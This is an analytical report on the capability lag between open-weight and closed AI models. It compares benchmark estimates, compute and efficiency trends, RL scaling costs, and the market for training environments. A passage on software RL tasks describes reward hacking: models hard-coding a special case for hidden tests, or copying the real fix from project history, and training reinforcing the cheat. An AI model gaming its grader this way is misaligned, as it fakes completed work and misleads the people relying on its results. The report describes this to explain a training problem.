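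Most of the mismatch comes from how the four-month figure accounts for noise. Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. The eight-point gap is the difference between the best estimates, with no allowance for noise. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

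The rest has to do with the closed frontier rising in steps. Suppose the best closed model has scored 150 since August, and a new closed model scores 158 on 1 January. On that day, an open model scoring 151 has a lag of zero and a gap of seven points, while one scoring 149 has a lag of at least five months and a gap of nine points. A two-point difference in score changes the lag by at least five months, so no fixed rate can convert points to months in both cases.

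The ECI scale is linear but its units are arbitrary, so the eight-point gap is easier to understand as a difference in task length. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. On that rough conversion, the best closed models of early 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones could.

### What the main measures found

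Epoch AI estimated earlier, in October 2025, that open models had trailed by 3.5 months since January 2023. Mozilla later made its own estimate using data from METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla had fitted trend lines to METR's data for open and closed models and found them 4.4 months apart.

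Much of the other work concerns cyber skills, for which governments have the most pressing reason to want a number. The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder reported a similar study of offensive tasks by Lyptus Research. Epoch AI has built a cyber version of its index, which combined about fifteen benchmarks when it first used it to examine Anthropic's Mythos models. On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, compares new Chinese models with earlier American ones across several fields, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (Z.ai is the current name of Zhipu AI.)

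| Measure | Design | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | ECI, averaged over score levels | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, general | ECI, averaged over days | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Trend lines through METR's task lengths | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, on release days | Five flagships, July 2024 to December 2026 | 64 to 175 days |
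| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, on release days | 23 record-setting open models, to June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months |
| CAISI, general | Tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general | Tests in several fields, some private | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, cyber | Internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber | 70 short tasks, plus simulated attacks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
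| Lyptus, in The Decoder, cyber | 291 offensive tasks | To early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | Cyber version of the ECI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rise in Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap, from "three months" to "four", is too small to show that open models fell further behind. The earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later one, and the method changed in between. For October 2025, Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance between the closed and open curves at each score level. For 2026, it compared them day by day. It also warned in October that it lacked scores for the newest open models, which probably made the gap look wider than it was then.

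AISI's estimate of the lag fell more, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, though neither range is an error bar. The lower end of the newer range comes from short tasks that each test a single skill, such as reverse engineering. On those, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The upper end comes from long simulated attacks, which also test whether a model can follow a plan over many steps. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

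Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag on cyber came in October, after AISI's figure, but it used a different model and different benchmarks, so it doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind. There is still reason to expect the lag to widen somewhat. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The closed models that AISI matched with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 all came out before those jumps, so a lag calculated from them can look short even though the next advance to match is much larger. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the April advances.

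UK AISI / CAISI gave a first indication of the gap in July. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

Extrapolating Mozilla's trend lines would repeat the mistake in Dborin's forecast of parity in December. In Mozilla's fit, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year and then lead. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has described the report as partly advocacy, and the 4.4-month gap is more useful as a description of mid-2026 than the two growth rates are as a forecast.

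In the Lyptus study, the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also trailed by 5.7 months, so the best of them could handle tasks about half as long. The study also found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 10.5-hour tasks with a limit of ten million tokens, but only 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million. At the study's doubling rate, that difference equals about ten months of progress, so a tester's choice of token limit can change a model's measured ability by more than the entire lag.

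Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails vary widely. yaroslavvb put it 2.2 months behind, at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and about eight in CAISI's broader comparison. Estimates for GLM-5.2 vary less, from 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index to about six in CAISI's general assessment. Because the result depends so much on the tests, a difference of a month or two between studies is not evidence of a trend. Most estimates of the general lag in 2026 fall between three and six months, but CAISI's result for DeepSeek suggests that they may be too favourable to open models.

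### Llama 3.1 405B, zero days or thirteen months behind

Estimates of how far open models trail depend on more than the choice of tests. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and three careful analysts have given very different estimates of its lag.

Raschka puts the model 71 days behind. Epoch AI saw no lag, considering it on par with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from the summer of 2025, used WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 deliberately unusual machine-learning tasks. It found that open developers needed more than a year to replicate GPT-4, and that Llama was the first open model to do so.

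Scores from Epoch AI suggest that Raschka's figure of 71 days is sound, though his series alone may not be enough to establish it. The series starts in May 2024, and counting back 71 days from 23 July leads to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. If the series contains no earlier closed model, it could not have shown a longer lag for Llama. In Epoch AI's table of October 2025, Llama has 128.1 points, GPT-4o has 128.4, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, has 126.8, so GPT-4o again looks like the first closed model to reach Llama's level. The figure is still fragile, because if Claude 3 Opus had scored a point and a half more, the lag would have been over four and a half months.

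So the start date doesn't explain the contrast with WeirdML. Raschka starts with an open model and looks back for its closed equal, while the WeirdML analysis starts with a closed model and counts the days until an open one matched it. The oldest version of GPT-4 that could attempt the benchmark dates from 13 June 2023, and Llama matched it 406 days later. Both counts can be right, because nobody published an open-weight model as good as GPT-4 for more than a year, and the one that then arrived was so much better than GPT-4 that closed models had reached its level only ten weeks before.

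The 406 days are more relevant to how quickly frontier results spread, because they measure how long a new ability stays with the companies that first have it. The 71 days measure how dated the best open model was in July 2024. Most of the headline figures also measure how dated open models are, rather than how long new abilities take to spread.

The same contrast appears in more recent data. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, OpenAI's o3 has 147.3 points, and the first open-weight model to score higher, Kimi K2.5, came out 286 days later. GPT-5 has 150.0 points, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 256 days. These gaps of eight to nine months are about twice the four-month average that Epoch calculated from the same index. Some of the difference comes from the allowance for noise. For example, GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 two weeks before Kimi K2.6 passed it. The rest comes from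 starting from the closed result.

### Following single results

Averages also don't show which results were reproduced quickly. The alternative is to take one closed-model result at a time and record when an open-weight model matched it.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a difficult contest for school students that requires full proofs. OpenAI's model was experimental and not available to the public. In November DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model for writing and checking proofs, and reported gold-medal performance on the same problems. The gap was about four months, close to that between o1-preview and R1. This is encouraging for developers trying to reproduce frontier results, because R1's training had left out proofs for lack of a reliable way to check them.

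| Result | First closed model | Open-weight match | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on WeirdML | GPT-4, June 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 13 months |
| o1's score on WeirdML | o1-preview, September 2024 | None by August 2025 | At least 11 months |
| o3's score on the ECI | o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| Olympiad gold | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months |
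| GPT-5's score on the ECI | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Opus 4.6's score on AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Opus 4.7's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, within a point | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months |
| Running any code on the target, ExploitBench | Several, by July 2026 | Not Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unmatched when tested |

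DeepSeek's R1 equalled o1 on contest mathematics in January 2025, within months of o1's release, but the row for o1 shows a longer lag on WeirdML. Neither R1 nor its May update reached o1 there, and by August the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were only roughly level with DeepSeek's. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* treats its conclusion as tentative because it had very few data points. Still, WeirdML's tasks were unusual enough that few developers would have trained for them, which makes them a fairer test of general ability than a well-known exam.

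Leaving out results that open models have not yet matched lowers the average lag, because the results that take longest are the most likely to be missing. In the table, the six matched results average seven months. Counting o1's score on WeirdML at its minimum of eleven months raises the average to seven and a half, so the true average is at least that. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record these cases as "at least this long" and often report the median, which can be known before every case is settled. Here the median of the seven dated results is about eight months, regardless of how long o1's score took to match.

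Seven results are too few for a reliable median, and they aren't a random sample. Two come from the same index, and all seven are included because somebody thought they were worth measuring. Very recent results can't add much either. The cryptography announcements that prompted Raschka's count were only hours old when he wrote, so the lag for any unmatched result among them could only have been recorded as at least zero days.

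### Sources of error

Cloutier and colleagues warned that developers can train for public benchmarks, which may explain both the two-month lag on Terminal-Bench and the lag of eleven months or more on WeirdML. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. If so, every lag measured on public benchmarks understates how far open models trail.

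CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rough check because it includes one public and one private test of software engineering. In SWE-bench Verified, the public test, a model has to fix known bugs in public code. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and hasn't published, it has to rewrite a command-line program in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public), % | PortBench (private), % |
|---|---|---|
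| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

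Part of that contrast arises because scores bunch together near 100%. Comparing odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one, so GLM-5.2 does fall further behind GPT-5.5 on the private test. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. If GLM-5.2 had simply been trained for SWE-bench, it should have fallen further behind Opus 4.8 as well. GPT-5.5 may just be particularly good at porting programs. The comparison supports Epoch's suspicion without proving it, and one private benchmark isn't enough to say how many months to add.

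Some public tests no longer show which model is better. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. An average that includes such tests will understate the gap between the models.

Mistakes in test set-up can also lower open models' scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommends. AISI did no special tuning for the open models it tested and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. These effects are likely smaller than those of token limits or test selection, but they show that not every correction lengthens the estimated lag.

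The changes to the Intelligence Index that complicated Dborin's forecast also complicate comparisons of single models. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and nine behind Fable 5.1 in September, but by then both the index's tests and the leading closed model had changed.

Leaving out unreleased closed models can only make the lag of open models look shorter than it is. Raschka counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI makes the same point about its index. Outsiders usually can't know how large the effect is, but o3 gives an idea of it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. An open-weight model reached o3's score on the ECI 286 days after the release, which was 403 days after the announcement.

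The other end of the measurement is also a problem, because publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. The figure for consumer hardware is older. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on it matched the frontier within a year.

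## Rising training costs against the falling price of a given capability

Training a frontier model gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's frontier model gets cheaper. Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as the followers, so it doesn't by itself narrow the gap between them.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six). Spending has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, partly because the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

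Developers also keep improving their methods and data, so later models need less compute to reach the same level. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year. With chips improving as well, the price of a given capability then falls about 4.5-fold a year (3 × 1.49). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. At that rate of decline, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $7 million by late December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3, which scores ten points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. The price therefore probably fell faster than 4.5-fold a year, although both reported costs are rough.

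### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, points out that this estimate covers only pretraining, in models from 2012 to 2023. It therefore leaves out the later stage of training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the threefold rate with a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess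 of about fourfold from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold a year, using the statistical method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability, C, rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same C a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, a saving of e^(0.297/0.168).

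The answer is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations imply annual falls by factors of about five and four, while Llama 3.1 implies a factor of about 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

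MIRI's estimate is much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year, because it measures how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls once a model has reached that level, which the post calls catch-up progress. For each level, the author looked for the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, then fitted a line through them over time. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 57-fold. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the figures include gains from post-training and distillation.

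Catch-up progress is the right measure for someone trying to match a frontier result, but it is hard to estimate well. Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from about a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall in required compute per year. A single pair of models can produce an extreme estimate. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher with about an eleventh of the compute. Over a full year, that rate would amount to a fall of more than 280-fold, which nobody would expect to continue.

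A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter withdrew the claim after the author removed both models and still got a median of 16× per year, though the weighted average fell to 44×. Two of the commenter's other objections are harder to answer. Later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The commenter still agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress. The author forecast 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

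Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. Another part may come from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If that pattern held, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a saving about 2.6 times smaller from the same invention. The experiment used far less compute than any modern model, so the exact number is unreliable, but a pattern like this would put followers at a disadvantage.

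All these estimates also rely on models that developers chose to train, which can bias the results in either direction. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* finds that estimates come out too high if developers with better methods tend to use less compute, and too low if they tend to use more. DeepSeek fits the first pattern. A factor of roughly three to ten a year seems a reasonable estimate for progress at the frontier, and catch-up is probably faster.

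### Why cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues plot performance against money spent on training. Better chips and methods raise the whole curve, so a fixed level of performance costs a developer less, which they call the access effect, and a fixed budget produces a better model, which they call the performance effect.

They imagine three developers: one with an enormous budget, one with a moderate budget and one individual. As efficiency improves, the richest is always the first to train a model with each new ability. The second gets there later, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the richest has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can afford.

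This argument assumes that budgets stay fixed and that everyone gets the improvements at once. Pilz and colleagues think that departures from these assumptions mostly favour the leaders, who have increased their spending faster than anyone else and no longer publish many of their methods. A ceiling on useful performance, however, lets everyone else catch up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can improve it very little. The same is true of a benchmark that the leaders have nearly solved.

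### How much time a compute lead buys

Real growth rates can now replace the illustrative one in the earlier formula for the lag. Let g be the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year, a the yearly gain in efficiency, and r the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. If the follower has the same methods and its compute grows just as fast, the lag in years is

L = ln(1/r) / ln(g·a)

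With g = 5, a = 3 and r = 0.1, the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. This illustrates how the trends interact, but the inputs are too uncertain for a forecast. An r of 0.1 may overstate the followers' relative spending, given how far Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu AI in 2025.

Ho and colleagues' results provide a check that doesn't use g or a. With their average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points on their scale, and the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute would therefore be about eight months behind, or between six and ten months if k comes from a single Llama generation.

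Now suppose that the follower learns each new method half a year late. Its efficiency is then what the leader's was six months ago, and the formula becomes

L = (ln(1/r) + 0.5 ln a) / ln(g·a)

The six-month delay raises the lag by only about two and a half months, to about 12.6 months, because with these numbers more than half the growth in effective compute comes from using more computation. Secrecy would delay followers longer if methods improved faster than threefold a year.

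A difference in growth rates matters more in the long run. If the follower's compute grows threefold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, r shrinks by 40% annually and the lag lengthens by about 2.3 months each year. Starting from 10 months, it would reach 17 after three years. If followers cannot buy or rent enough chips to keep pace, even a modest shortfall in growth would eventually add more to the lag than a half-year delay in learning the leaders' methods.

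The leaders may not be able to keep up fivefold growth either. *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of that supply, and that they may have much of it within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more on how quickly manufacturers can make chips.

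If the followers' compute kept growing fivefold a year while the leaders' growth slowed, the followers would catch up. But if everyone's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be almost 14 months behind instead of 10, because both would be progressing more slowly. A longer lag can therefore mean that the frontier has slowed down, even if the leaders' advantage in compute hasn't grown.

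### Why followers do better than this

Epoch's average lag of four months in early 2026 implies r = 15^(−1/3), or about 0.4. If compute and shared methods alone determined the lag, the best open-weight developer would need around 40% of the leader's compute. None of the available figures suggests that the main followers have close to that much.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. From that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of 10 months, but R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, less than half that time.

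Part of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch measures the lag. The six-month average under its stricter rule implies an r of about 0.26. Open-weight models took eight to nine months to pass GPT-5 and o3, which implies an r of only 0.12 to 0.15. In those two cases, they did little better than a tenfold shortage of compute would suggest.

Faster efficiency gains would also shorten the lag. The table holds the leader's compute growth at fivefold a year and varies only the efficiency gain.

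| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Share of compute implied by a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 41% |
| 6× | 8 months | 32% |
| 10× | 7 months | 27% |
| 16× | 6 months | 23% |
| 60× | 5 months | 15% |

The last two rows use MIRI's catch-up rates, so they give the time until a follower can afford a capability level that the leader has already reached. The results, five to six months, are close to the measured lag, but they aren't independent evidence that the formula works, because the catch-up rates come partly from the same quick releases by DeepSeek and others that need explaining. The lag is probably this short because a level gets cheaper much faster after somebody has reached it. The likely reasons include distillation, published research and the knowledge that a result is possible. If any of these stopped helping followers, the lag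 could move back towards the values in the upper rows even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

The ratio is also hard to pin down, and the estimated lag depends heavily on which closed model one picks. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and three days later Moonshot released Kimi K2, trained with 3 × 10²⁴. With those figures r is 0.006, and the formula gives a lag of almost two years for Kimi K2. But Kimi K2's ECI score matched that of o1-preview, which was released ten months earlier. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so it is a poor standard for the leaders.

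A company's total compute is a better guide to how much research it can do, although much of that compute serves customers. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five of the top developers use for research, training and running models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Such estimates could eventually replace the guess of a tenth, at least for the leaders.

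### When reinforcement learning becomes expensive

R1 appeared quickly partly because the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that DeepSeek had to add took little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining the base model. Leading labs soon used far more compute for RL. The paper cites an increase of more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

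Suppose a follower had to reproduce a larger version of R1-Zero's run. At ten times the compute, the RL would use nearly 40% as much compute as pretraining, cost about $2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, and occupy the same 512 chips for 80 days instead of eight. At a hundred times, it would use almost four times as much compute as pretraining, cost about $20 million, and occupy the chips for more than two years. To finish quickly, the follower would need a much larger cluster. An open-weight base model would also be less of a head start, because most of the cost would come after pretraining.

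The best share of a training budget to put into RL seems to rise as the budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found this by fitting a formula to models trained with different amounts of pretraining and RL, then using it to compare 400 ways of splitting each budget.

Pretraining is still necessary. Models that had seen more pretraining data improved more with each additional unit of RL compute. The chance that a single attempt succeeds depended more on RL, while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds depended more on pretraining. A follower trying to match a frontier model therefore can't save on one stage by spending more on the other.

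There is some good news for followers in the way RL results level off. Khatri and colleagues found that, for a given model and set of training problems, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the RL compute, C_mid is the amount needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1 and the leader has used nine times C_mid, the leader has achieved 90% of the possible gain, and a follower with a tenth of that compute has achieved 47%. If both then increase their compute tenfold, the leader reaches 99% and the follower 90%.

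On a fixed set of problems, a large advantage in RL compute eventually stops making much difference, which is the same ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. To keep benefiting from more compute, the leader has to raise the ceiling with a better model or better methods, or find new problems to train on. A follower that lacks those problems can't close the gap just by running RL for longer.

The curve also lets a developer with few chips abandon a poor recipe early, so failed attempts waste less compute. In their largest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half and predicted the second half closely. They also published their recipe. One of its most valuable parts was a small fix, which the Chinese open-weight developer MiniMax had described earlier, that performs one step of the calculation at higher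 numerical precision. This raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and extra compute alone could not have made up the difference. But Khatri and colleagues worked mostly on mathematics with checkable answers, the kind of problem that had made R1 easy to train, so their curves may be a poor guide to long tasks with slow or unreliable graders.

### The experiments behind the final run

Most published training costs cover only the run that produced the finished model. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3, for example, excludes the earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run. At $2 per chip-hour, the figure comes to about 2.8 million hours, close to the roughly 2.7 million hours of pretraining implied by Khatri and colleagues' percentage.

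That missing part can be large. Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total, at least four times as many as its largest run. If DeepSeek had needed experiments in the same proportion, the compute bill for V3 would have been over $22 million. There is no reason to think the proportion was the same, but the example shows why $5.6 million is a poor estimate of a newcomer's cost of developing V3 without a recipe.

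Developers that copy the leaders do not seem to avoid these costs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spent much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders and from each other. A developer that knows a method works, or even has a description of it, still has to find the settings that suit its own model and data.

Costly RL makes reproduction harder because some of the experiments have to be large too. Khatri and colleagues found that a method that looks better in a small run can turn out worse in a large one. They tested individual design choices in runs of up to 16,000 chip-hours, about a sixth of the chip-hours in R1-Zero's entire RL run, though on newer and faster chips. If the leaders' RL has grown as much as the figures for o3 and Grok 4 suggest, a follower may need test runs that cost more than all of R1's reasoning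 training.

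## Training environments and agentic data held by the leading labs

Reinforcement learning stops improving a model once it has learned what its practice problems can teach, so a developer that wants to go further needs new problems. Anyone could collect contest mathematics problems, but for agentic work somebody has to build an RL environment, which consists of the tools the model may use and the files, accounts or simulated programs they act on. Each task in the environment has a prompt and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Most of the trade in environments is private, so a rival could understand the training method perfectly and still lack the material to reproduce a lab's results.

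### One software task from start to finish

Engineers can turn a bug that has already been fixed into a training task. Suppose a billing program split $100 into three instalments of $33.33, losing a cent, and the project's maintainers later fixed it. An engineer takes the code from just before the fix and packages it in a container, an isolated software environment that can run in thousands of copies at once. The prompt describes the bug, while the tests that the maintainers wrote with their fix stay hidden from the model.

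The model gets tools for running commands and editing files. It might search the project for the instalment code, write a script that reproduces the fault, change a line, run the existing tests, find that the change broke something else and try again. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with public environments and allowed up to 200 such turns per attempt. When the model submits its work, the grader runs the hidden tests and rewards the attempt if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. The algorithm then compares several attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek's did for mathematics, and makes every step of the successful ones more likely, including any mistakes.

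The grader checks only the test results. If the hidden tests cover only $100 split three ways, a model can write a special case for that sum and get the full reward without fixing the fault. Another known trick is to search the project's stored history for the maintainers' later fix and copy it. Training can reinforce this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, very strongly. If fifteen honest attempts fail and a sixteenth cheats, GRPO favours the cheat as heavily as it would a single correct answer. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, and robustness against reward hacking was the quality those people mentioned most consistently. Graders are rarely robust to it on the first try.

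Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI stopped using the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified after it examined 138 of the problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on AI data companies. (OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.)

Most mathematics problems need no environment, because a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. But Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based checker rejected a fair number of right answers, so they had a small language model recheck every rejection. Attempts at mathematics problems are also much shorter than attempts at tasks that need an environment. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens when Hugging Face collected them, while *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells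 software environments, assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, about 80 times as many.

Hard tasks also need more attempts. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success to learn from, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

### What environments cost

| What a developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
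| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Barber and Denain collected these prices, taking the first from SemiAnalysis. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis's account of the market, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas. At $20,000 each, these would have cost several million dollars, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

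Training tasks can cost more than the computing for reasoning training. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million, whereas the computing for R1's whole reasoning stage cost $294,000.

Developers pay for the computing used to train a model on a task as well as for the task itself, and a bad task wastes both. Mechanize estimates the computing at $2,400 per task, assuming the task is used five times and each use takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480. It concludes that developers should pay more for good tasks, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells them. Mechanize attributes the figure of 64 attempts to R1, but DeepSeek's own account gives 16, which would reduce the total to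 $600. Either way, the computing costs roughly as much as the task.

The best-known figure for total spending comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this intended spending with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Even $1 billion would therefore be a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier, but a very large sum for most developers of open-weight models.

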